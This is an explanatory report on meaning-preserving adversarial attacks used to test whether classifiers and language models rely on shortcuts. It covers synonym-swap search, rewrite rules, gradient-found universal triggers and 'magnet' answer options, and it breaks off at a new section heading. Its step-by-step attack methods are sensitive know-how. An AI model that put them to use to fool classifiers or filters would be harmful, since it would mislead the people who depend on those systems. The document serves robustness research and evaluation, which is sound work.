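# Meaning-preserving adversarial attacks as a test for shortcuts in machine learning models

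## What is a shortcut, and how can a harmless change expose one?

A meaning-preserving adversarial attack is a search for a change to an input that alters a machine learning model's prediction but not the input's meaning. Research on such attacks developed in computer security, where spammers, for instance, added innocent words to their messages to get past filters. Researchers can also use the attacks to find out what a model bases its predictions on, and in particular whether it has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data but relies on a cue other than the one the task is about, so it fails when the two cues indicate different answers.

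Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a review, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "horse" or "positive". It learns from training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct labels. Its developers then measure its accuracy on test data, which they kept out of training. They usually get the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so any oddity in the collection turns up in both sets, and a model that exploits it will do well on the test.

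About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, carried a source tag in a corner, and nobody had noticed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that one classifier recognised horses largely by this tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures markedly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a deep neural network tuned on the same collection. Both models had excellent test accuracy, so their scores did not reveal that one of them relied on the tag.

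The link between tag and horse is a spurious correlation, a link in the data between a cue and the right answer that does not belong to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes such correlations in the data from shortcuts, which appear only when a model bases its decisions on them. The correlation need not be an accident of how the data were collected, as it was with the tags. Waterbirds really do live near water, but a classifier that relies on the background will still mislabel a landbird in front of a lake.

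### Rules that pass the usual test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted shape.

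Nothing in the training pictures ruled this out, because at least three rules fit them: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). A shortcut is a rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. The intended rule, here shape, works on both. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails even on similar test data. Geirhos and colleagues explain several known failures as shortcuts. Image classifiers missed cows on beaches because the cows in their training data stood on grass. A pneumonia detector did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia.

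Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that people can differ on what that is. If someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the proper cue and the plumage the spurious one. Somebody therefore has to decide what the task is about before any test can find a shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they list three in use. The first is whatever gives high accuracy on familiar data and fails when the data shift. The second is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and the third is any feature that a small adversarial change can disrupt. The first two are broadly compatible, since correlations without a causal basis are the ones most likely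 to change from one setting to another. The third is too broad for this report because it would make every successful attack the discovery of a shortcut by definition, so attacks could not be used to test whether a model relies on one.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) makes the first view more precise by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use. The paper defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part.

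### From a flip to a dependence

Deliberately misleading inputs first drew wide attention in image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the figures for their best-known case, in which a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after a change that no person could see, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.1 and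 10,000 inputs, the total rises by 7, though no single pixel has visibly changed.

A flip is a change in a model's prediction when its input is edited, and an attack is a search, within stated limits, for an edit that causes a flip. Readers can see edits to text, so these edits must be harmless for some reason other than being invisible. An edit is meaning-preserving if a competent reader judges that the input still means the same thing. It is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, even if the meaning changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" changes what a review says but not how favourable it is.

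A text example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in a test set. The added clause is always true, so logically it cannot change the correct label. But the accuracy of the best of six models fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, and guessing would get 33%.

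What follows from such a result? Write an input as a meaning m together with a surface form s, the wording, spelling or layout that happens to carry it. Suppose

1. the right answer depends only on m, and
2. f(m, s) differs from f(m, s′), where f is the model's prediction and s′ another surface form.

Then f is not a function of m alone, so the model depends on s. We also know that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, even if we don't know the right answer. The argument holds for any model that always returns the same output for the same input. It also holds for answer-preserving edits if m stands for whatever part of the content the answer depends on.

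*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the invariance that a model using a shortcut lacks. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if some irrelevant property had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to that property if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. A single edit to the property that changes the prediction shows that f is not invariant, but no finite number of edits that leave the prediction unchanged can prove that it is.

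Supposition 1 is the vulnerable part of the argument, because it usually rests on someone's reading of the text. Tanaka and colleagues found a setting where it can be proved. Their models use numerical features of a mathematical function to predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding its lowest point. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale unevenly while keeping the order doesn't affect how either one behaves, but it does change many of the features. A model with all the features had an R² (the share of variation in the answers that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both.

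### Three claims, and what a flip says about each

"The model depends on s" is still a far cry from "the model has learned a shortcut". There are three claims in play:

(a) The model depends on s.

(b) It learned to do so because s went with the label in the training data.

(c) It will fail where that link breaks.

A flip establishes (a) and nothing more. A shortcut needs all three, and the other two call for evidence of a different sort.

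In the horse case, the edits showed that the classifier depended on the tag, and a look through the photographs suggested where that dependence came from. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought the classifier would probably miss horses in real-world pictures, which rarely have the tag. That forecast is very reasonable, but it could be made without testing the classifier on such pictures.

With "and false is not true", the suspected cue is the word "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses often used a negation to contradict the premise, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in the data. Naik and colleagues also tried adding "and true is true", which has no negation, and the same model's accuracy still fell to 47.2%. So 27 of the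 35 points lost with "and false is not true" are also lost without any "not". In all six models, the version with "not" lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points more, and that difference is better evidence about negation than the full 35-point fall. The flips showed that the models depended on something in the added words, but not what it was.

The panda example is even harder to diagnose, because the prediction depends on a pattern of faint changes spread over the whole image, and there is no tag or word to look up in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues say only that a successful meaning-preserving attack is a sign that "something akin to shortcut learning" may be going on. Whether the changed prediction comes from a pattern that really does predict the label (a non-robust feature) or from a quirk of one model is a separate question.

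Tanaka and colleagues come closest to showing all three. Stretching the functions did not change the right answers but made the predictions worse, which shows dependence. On ordinary test functions, the full model scored 0.85 and the confined model 0.45, so the extra features carried information there. On the stretched functions, the full model scored lower than the confined one, which shows failure, though the experimenters had distorted those functions on purpose.

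Without a further experiment, theory can only partly establish that a model's dependence on a cue will lead to failure. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor in the training setting is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new one. Cause and effect must work the same way in both settings, the overall share of each label must stay fixed, and only the non-causal link between cue and label can change. Some causal structures require further conditions. This result is a good reason to want invariance, but we can't use it to predict that a particular model will fail in a particular setting because its prediction flipped in a test.

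### A worked example

Suppose a classifier learns to sort film reviews from 1,000 examples, 500 positive and 500 negative. The word "films" occurs in 160 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. The word "film" is equally common in both. The classifier is a naive Bayes model of a simple kind that ignores absent words: it gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The weight is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in positive reviews divided by its frequency in negative ones. For "films" that is

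ln((160/500) / (40/500)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

and for "film" it is ln 1 = 0. Now change "a treat for lovers of French film" to "a treat for lovers of French films". Hardly any reader would say that the meaning had changed, but the total rises by 1.39. What happens to the prediction depends on the rest of the review.

| Score of the other words | Total with "film" | Total with "films" | Estimated chance of "positive" | Flip? |
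|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.39 | 27% → 60% | yes |
| −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.61 | 5% → 17% | no |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.89 | 62% → 87% | no |

The model uses the same rule in every row. Only reviews whose other words score between −1.39 and 0 can flip, so the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a flip) depends on how many reviews are close to the decision boundary as well as how strong the cue is. That the second row doesn't flip is not evidence that the model ignores "films".

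It is therefore better to look at the score than at the label alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the general form of the sum above. Let S be the cue and Y the label, with Y = 1 for "positive". Setting the cue to the value s shifts the model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p, by

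λ(s) = ln [P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)]

whatever the rest of the text contains. The result assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly and that, among reviews with the same label, the cue is independent of the rest of the relevant content. Real models will meet neither condition perfectly, and the shift will vary from one input to the next. Matton and colleagues accordingly average it over many inputs and take the average as a measure of the shortcut's strength.

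In this example, the weight shows how much the model relies on the word "films", and the counts explain why. Whether that reliance is harmful depends on where the model is used next. It helps on a second website where "films" again occurs in four positive reviews for every negative one. On a third website, where the proportions are reversed, the correct weight would be −1.39. The model still adds 1.39, which pushes the score in the wrong direction for four out of five reviews containing the word.

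### Other ways of looking

Tests that edit the input, called perturbation tests, are one of several ways to look for shortcuts, and the others provide evidence about different claims. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, calls tests that use harmless edits invariance tests, as opposed to sensitivity tests, which change the meaning just enough to change the right answer.

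A new test set in which the suspected link is absent or reversed measures failure directly. Gururangan and colleagues built something close to this by collecting the test examples that a classifier could not solve from the hypothesis alone. One of the stronger models of 2018 got 77.0% on a full test set and 64.1% on these harder examples. It is hard to attribute such a drop to a particular cue, because the examples may be harder for other reasons.

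Researchers can inspect the data for shortcuts before there is any model to test. The hypothesis-only classifier was right on 67% of one collection, where always choosing the most common label would have got 34%, so the collection offered a shortcut. This does not show whether a given model used it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every word in realistic text will correlate with the label to some extent. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, for example, "pizza" predicts praise, although swapping the dish never changes whether a sentence is favourable. A word can also affect the right answer without correlating with the label. If "is" and "isn't" are equally common in favourable and unfavourable sentences, and the adjectives balance out too, then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" correlates with the label, yet changing either one reverses the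 right answer. Identifying the cues that matter therefore requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction. One such map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the corner of the horse pictures. They then examined the photographs to see what was there, and cut and pasted the tag to check that it affected the prediction. A map can suggest a cue nobody had thought of, whereas someone has to suspect a cue before choosing to edit it by hand.

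## How are these attacks built, and how do many flips point to one shortcut?

A program searches for the edits, so an attack can begin without anyone suspecting a particular cue. But a search that succeeds on a thousand inputs returns a thousand edits, while a shortcut is a single rule that the model applies to many inputs. Researchers therefore have to find what connects the flips before they can identify a shortcut. The main methods here date from 2018 to 2021, and the models they targeted are long out of date. The figures are therefore historical, but the reasoning from flips to causes has changed much less than the models have.

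### Replacing words until the prediction flips

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. It is a black-box attack, meaning it can submit texts to the model and read the probability of each label but cannot see the model's internals. Given a text that the model labels correctly, TextFooler works as follows.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. The result is the word's importance score.
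2. It sets aside common function words such as "the" and "when", and takes the most important of the remaining words.
3. It lists the 50 nearest synonyms of that word. For this it uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words of similar meaning lie close together.
4. It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a second program, which compares vectors for whole sentences.
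5. It tries each remaining synonym. If any of them flips the prediction, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label furthest and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for some review, and 0.70 after the word "contrived" is removed. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.20. If the probability had fallen to 0.40 instead, "positive" would have risen from 0.10 to 0.60 and become the prediction. The importance would then be the fall in "negative" plus the rise in "positive", or 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

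BERT, a network that learns from a large body of general text before its training on a particular task, labelled 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it replaced about a sixth of the words. On longer reviews, averaging 215 words, changing only 6% of the words reduced its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The search queried the model an average of 1,134 times for each of these longer reviews.

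One of the altered reviews originally described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a recurrent network's classification of the review changed. If the two versions mean the same thing, which is often doubtful with this attack, the flip supports claim (a), that the model depends on the surface form. But because three words changed at once, the flip can be attributed only to the three changes together.

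Asking which word caused the flip doesn't help much. Suppose the film-review classifier from the previous section gives a review a score of −1.2, and the search finds three replacements that each add 0.5. After two replacements, the score is −0.2 and the prediction is still "negative". The third raises the score to +0.3 and flips the prediction, although it adds no more than each of the other two.

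The way the attack picks words is also a problem. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same number of words at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. So the ranking does find words that matter to the model, but these include words that ought to matter. A critic who calls a situation "contrived" is complaining, and a good classifier should use that word. If the model hasn't learned that "engineered" can express the same complaint, the flip reveals a gap in its vocabulary and need not involve any irrelevant cue. The program also skips a list of words that includes "none", so it can't replace some negation cues, which are among the best-known shortcuts in text.

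Many of the flips were also specific to one model, which is another reason for caution. Models trained on the same reviews are exposed to the same spurious correlations, so an edit that exploits one of them should often fool several models. But when Jin and colleagues gave BERT long reviews altered to fool a recurrent network, it still labelled 87.9% of them correctly. Transfer was greater in natural language inference, where two other models correctly labelled only 55% and 58% of the examples altered to fool BERT. Those errors could have a common cause in the inference data, but the attack can't identify it.

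### From single flips to rewrite rules

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classes a single adversarial example as a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction, and a rewrite rule as a global explanation, because it describes the model's behaviour in general. Its example of a global explanation comes from *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which presents a procedure for turning flips into rules.

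The procedure starts with paraphrases. A translation program renders a sentence x into French and Portuguese and then back into English, which yields many alternative wordings, each with a probability P(x′ | x). These probabilities aren't comparable from one sentence to the next, since a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

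S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

The program treats a paraphrase as equivalent if its score S is at least 0.0008, a threshold that was set using the judgements of paid online workers. It tries the paraphrases in order of S until one flips the prediction. For a picture containing a tray, a model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to "Which color is the tray?".

Next, the program generalises the changes into candidate rules. It finds the shortest stretch of text that changed (What → Which), then adds the neighbouring word (What color → Which color), and then replaces words by their parts of speech (What NOUN → Which NOUN). The program applies every candidate to the whole collection and drops those whose output is equivalent in meaning to the original less than 90% of the time. What → Which fails this test because it also produces "Which is he doing?". The program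 then picks from the remaining rules one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new flips, with closer paraphrases counting for more. It leaves out any rule that only flips inputs already covered by another rule. Finally, people review the selected rules and reject those that alter the meaning.

The human check was essential. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to judge 20 rules for each of two tasks. On average, these judges accepted fewer than nine of the rules for questions about pictures and about 17 of those for film reviews. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which is harmless in some questions but turns others into nonsense.

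Each accepted rule flips a small share of the predictions that had been correct. In the model that answers questions about pictures, What NOUN → Which NOUN flipped 3.9% of them, and changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%. Four rules of this sort together flipped more than 10%. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, What NOUN → Which NOUN flipped 1%, and adding a second question mark flipped 3%.

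The same 26 experts also tried writing their own rules, up to ten per task, with immediate feedback on how many predictions each rule flipped. Their rules flipped 3.0% of the correct predictions on picture questions and 3.3% on reviews. The machine-found rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and checking those rules took less time than writing their own. The program's advantage was in finding edits that work on many inputs. Results were much closer for individual inputs, where online workers with ten attempts found a flip for 34% of the picture questions and the program's best paraphrase produced one for 36%.

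A rule makes claim (a) far more informative because it identifies the surface property on which the model depends and shows the dependence across many inputs. It does not establish claim (b), that the dependence comes from a link between that property and the label in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues know that the picture model mishandles "Which" because the training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". They suspect that the trouble with "colour" similarly comes from data collected mostly from Americans. But a word that never occurs in training cannot be correlated with any answer there, so the model's fault in these cases comes from a gap in the data, not from a spurious correlation learned from the missing word.

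The film reviews contain a better candidate for a shortcut. In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turned negative predictions positive, and changing "film" to "movie" turned positive predictions negative. We would expect this if "film" were more common in favourable training reviews, like the word "films" in the worked example above. For the rule this → that, one negative prediction became positive and one positive prediction became negative. A model that only gave each word a fixed weight could not produce both flips, though this model also uses pairs of words. Recording the direction of every flip would therefore be an easy way to separate the rules that might reflect a spurious correlation from those that probably don't. Someone would still need to count the words in the training reviews, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't report those counts.

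They tried to repair the models by applying the accepted rules to the training data and retraining on the enlarged set. On test inputs rewritten with the same rules, the picture model's error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and the review model's from 12.6% to 3.4%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. This confirms that the models can do the task without depending on these wordings. It is poor evidence for (b), because adding "Which" questions to the training data would help just as much if the errors came from a gap in the data as if they came from a correlation in it.

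Jin and colleagues had much less success when they retrained BERT on texts altered by TextFooler: its accuracy on short reviews under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. But their test was harder. TextFooler searched for new weaknesses in the retrained model, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues tested theirs on the same rules it had just been trained to withstand. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that rules capture a common cause and single flips don't.

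### One word for every input

A rewrite rule applies only to inputs that contain the text it replaces. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a more general attack, which they call a universal trigger. This is a short string of words that produces a chosen prediction when placed in front of any input.

Their search needs access to the inside of the model. It begins with a dummy trigger such as "the the the" in front of a batch of inputs, and measures the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if the word vector e of a trigger word moved slightly in any direction. For every word in the vocabulary, with vector e′, the program can then estimate the effect of substituting it as

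(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient averaged over the batch. It tries out the most promising substitutes, keeps the best and repeats the process until the trigger stops improving. Because the gradient is an average over many inputs, a word that helps with only one of them has little chance.

Wallace and colleagues attacked natural language inference models by adding one word to the start of each hypothesis. They used SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. When the word was "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. The accuracy of a third model, which had not been used to find the word, fell from 90.88% to 0.50% on the same examples. Such complete transfer strongly suggests that the cause is something the models share, most likely their training data.

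Wallace and colleagues then checked the data. For each word and each label, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))],

which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. (In the worked example, "films" has a PMI of ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 with "positive" and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 with "negative", and the difference between the two is the word's weight, 1.39.) Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. Most of the other triggers for contradiction were in the top 1%, among them "nothing", "sleeping" and, less predictably, "cats". Besides negation, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, the workers who wrote the hypotheses had other stock ways to contradict a picture caption. They could say that the people in it are sleeping, which contradicts any activity, or naked, which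 contradicts any description of clothes.

So far this is a correlation between two lists of words, but Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took words with a high PMI for contradiction from the data, without searching the model, and put them in front of entailment examples. One model's accuracy on these examples fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is the best evidence for claim (b) in the studies described so far, because PMI in the data was enough to predict which words would work on the model.

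In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, a 2019 study of sentence vectors, 58.4% of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions, where chance would give 33.3%. Negation is therefore a useful cue for contradiction in SNLI, but it is wrong in about two cases in five. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) examined which words mattered most to a model's predictions on unaltered SNLI examples. Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradiction, it ranked first. Testing unaltered examples matters because a model could react strongly to a word in a strange position and still make little use of it in ordinary sentences.

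The triggers do not preserve meaning. Putting "nobody" in front of "a man is outdoors" gives a string that is hardly English, and a reader forced to choose a label might well choose contradiction. A flip points to a shortcut only if the right answer stays the same, and here it may not. The result for "tv" is more persuasive than the one for "nobody" because "tv" doesn't deny anything.

In sentiment analysis, the same weakness can make a result worthless. Wallace and colleagues excluded obviously emotional words from their search and found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for more natural-sounding triggers and found "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Because those words are negative, a classifier that switches to a negative label when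 a review opens with them is working correctly.

The search for an attack can include a requirement to preserve meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) attacked models that check claims against evidence. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere". When the search also had to keep each claim close to its original meaning, triggers were harder to find and did less damage. Some of the power of unrestricted triggers evidently comes from changing what the text says. A more recent approach avoids this problem by using a task where an irrelevant addition cannot change the answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) append unrelated sentences to maths problems and find that these mislead reasoning models. But maths problems don't have a small set of labels, so one cannot look for the cause in a simple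 table of words and labels.

The tracing can fail even when the data is available. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, where the answer to a question is a phrase copied from a paragraph. A trigger containing "new york" made one model return exactly that phrase for 46.7% of all "where" questions, compared with 16.9% for "new york" alone. Surrounding "new york" with words chosen because they often occur next to the answers to "where" questions raised the rate only to 19.9%, so that association seems to explain little of the trigger's effect. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time. The models apparently selected a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", and made little use of the rest of the question. This may well be a shortcut, but a list of suspicious words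 would not have revealed it.

### Magnet options

In a multiple-choice question, an attacker can replace one wrong answer with another without changing the passage, the question or the correct answer. This edit doesn't depend on a paraphrase. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) used this kind of edit to build an attack with RACE, a collection of nearly 100,000 questions about some 28,000 passages.

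The tests covered BERT and two related networks, ALBERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version. All six were first trained on general text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on RACE. For each of the four options, a model reads the passage, the question and that option, and produces a single score. It then chooses the option with the highest score. Because an option's score doesn't depend on the other options, finding out how an additional option would have scored takes little computation.

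Lin and colleagues collected all the options belonging to 2,093 questions, 8,372 in total, and scored them as answers to questions about other passages. For irrelevant option k, let T(i, k) be 1 if its score on question i beats the scores of all four original options, and 0 otherwise. The interference score is the average over N questions:

T(k) = (1/N) × [T(1, k) + T(2, k) + … + T(N, k)].

An interference score of 0.3 means that the model would have preferred this irrelevant answer to all the answers offered in 30% of the questions. A perfect model would score 0 for every option, and a model that makes unsystematic mistakes would have similar scores above 0 for all options. Systematic mistakes would therefore appear as differences in score between options. Each irrelevant option is a rough matched control for the others, meaning a comparison edit that differs only in the property being tested,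 because the questions and the procedure stay the same and only the option's wording changes.

In a random sample of 1,000 irrelevant options, the average interference score was between 0.06 and 0.07 for the three base models, but options that combine other options, such as "all the above", had the highest scores, at around 0.8. Lin and colleagues call options that models often pick in this way "magnet options". Some magnet options don't mention other options. For example, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" scored about 0.34 on average, in questions about passages that had nothing to do with a film.

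After the program had compared scores, Lin and colleagues ran the attack by replacing one wrong option in every test-set question with the same magnet. The accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Original questions | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.614 | 0.094 | 0.381 |
| BERT-large | 0.681 | 0.167 | 0.524 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.683 | 0.217 | 0.334 |
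| ALBERT-large | 0.752 | 0.064 | 0.506 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.738 | 0.166 | 0.656 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.846 | 0.297 | 0.798 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. With "A, B and C", five of the six models scored lower, so they were favoring the magnet rather than guessing. But the two magnets had very different effects. RoBERTa-large, the best model, lost 55 points to "A, B and C" and only 5 to the sentence about the movie, so its headline drop to 0.297 reflects a weakness to one unusual type of answer.

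Twenty people also answered 20 questions each online, ten in their original form and ten with a magnet. Their accuracy was 0.90 on the original questions and 0.94 on the altered ones. The two sets contained different questions and the gap is only eight answers out of 200, so it is not good evidence that magnets help people. But the magnets did not visibly lower accuracy, which supports the assumption that people could still recognise the right answer.

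The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because they score each option without access to the others. A person who sees "all the above" or "A, B and C" can check whether the answers it refers to are all true. A model can at most learn how often an answer of this form is correct, given the passage and the question. Four of the ten magnets in the human test were of this type. The design of the models practically forces them to use a shortcut on these four, but not on the sentence about the movie, which can be judged on its own.

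This is very good evidence for claim (a) because the edit doesn't change the right answer, the effect covers the whole test set, and comparison with thousands of other irrelevant options shows that an arbitrary replacement would have little effect.

### Where the pull of the magnets comes from

Two findings bear on claim (b). First, interference scores for the same options had an average correlation of about 0.76 between models. An option that scored high in one model usually scored high in the others, which a quirk of one trained network would not produce. Second, it made little difference whether an option came from the training questions or the test questions. The models had therefore not simply memorised answers that had been right before, and must have been responding to some more general property.

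The shared cause could still lie in the models' pretraining text rather than in RACE. To test this, Lin and colleagues calculated interference scores before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated in all three base models (correlations between −0.01 and −0.03), and they concluded that fine-tuning overrides the earlier biases and introduces new ones.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because, before fine-tuning, the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score, hasn't been trained for the task. The scores are therefore close to arbitrary and would hardly correlate with anything. In a fairer comparison, using models in which only that layer had been trained, the correlations were 0.07 for BERT, 0.09 for RoBERTa and 0.23 for ALBERT. These are still small and point to fine-tuning as the main source, but they don't exclude a contribution from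 the general text.

Lin and colleagues don't report how often "all of the above" is the right answer in the RACE questions that offer it. If the figure were, say, 60%, giving that option a high score would be an excellent policy on RACE, and (b) would be all but established for that family. Exam writers may well make it the right answer that often, since the phrase takes some planning to use. Lin and colleagues also don't say what the movie sentence and others like it have in common. Wallace and colleagues did look up their cue, "nobody", in the training data, which is the most direct check other than planting a shortcut on purpose.

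Retraining removed most of the effect. Lin and colleagues took the 400 options with the highest interference scores and added a random one to each training question as a fifth option, which was always wrong. With "A, B and C" in the test, scores rose from 0.094 to 0.576 for BERT-base, from 0.217 to 0.681 for ALBERT-base, and from 0.166 to 0.725 for RoBERTa-base. Accuracy on the original questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Interference scores also fell for 600 high-scoring options that were not used in retraining, so the models had not simply memorized which options to reject.

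With the sentence about the movie, the retrained models did better than on the original questions (0.670 against 0.601 for BERT). This makes sense because the magnet replaces a wrong answer designed to be tempting, so a model that can ignore the magnet has three serious options left instead of four. The original accuracy is therefore too low a baseline for the attack, and the drops in the table somewhat understate the harm done by the magnets.

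The retraining may have succeeded by replacing one shortcut with its opposite. The added options were never correct, so a model could do well by learning that answers like "all of the above" are wrong. The attacked test would not expose this, since the magnet is always wrong there too. Checking for it would require separate results for the questions where "all of the above" is the right answer, and Lin and colleagues give only overall accuracies.

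Later work on "None of the above" suggests the worry is real. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that 28 language models performed well when this phrase replaced a wrong answer, but lost 30 to 50% of their performance when it replaced the right one. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on both types of question. With the simpler of two training methods, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 49.5% where "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 55.0% where it was wrong. The model had apparently learned, in part, to choose the phrase more often.

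The attacked test supports claim (c), that the model will fail where the link breaks. The magnet appears in every question and is never right, so the link is broken throughout the test, and the model clearly fails there. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real exams use such answers as decoys, and a test set that offers "A, B and C" in every question gives little evidence about that.

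Researchers still swap wrong options to test newer models, which read all the answers together. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67.3% right when the wrong answers were less famous than the right one, 65.1% when they were chosen at random, and 58.7% when they were the most famous available. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6%, 62.8% and 55.4%. Because these wrong answers are at least relevant to the question, a famous one might also be more plausible, but Abdallah and colleagues found only a weak relation between fame and rated plausibility. The results therefore support (a) for fame as a cue. Establishing (b) is harder than it was for SNLI because the two models' training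 data are not public, so outsiders cannot count how often the famous answer was the right one.

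## When does a change really preserve meaning?

A flipped prediction shows that a model depends on surface form only if the edit did not change the correct answer. TextFooler and similar attacks use a program to judge this, and people who read the edited texts often disagree with the program. Some published flips are therefore reasonable responses to a text whose meaning has changed, and counting them as errors exaggerates how much the models depend on wording.

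### Four constraints on an edit

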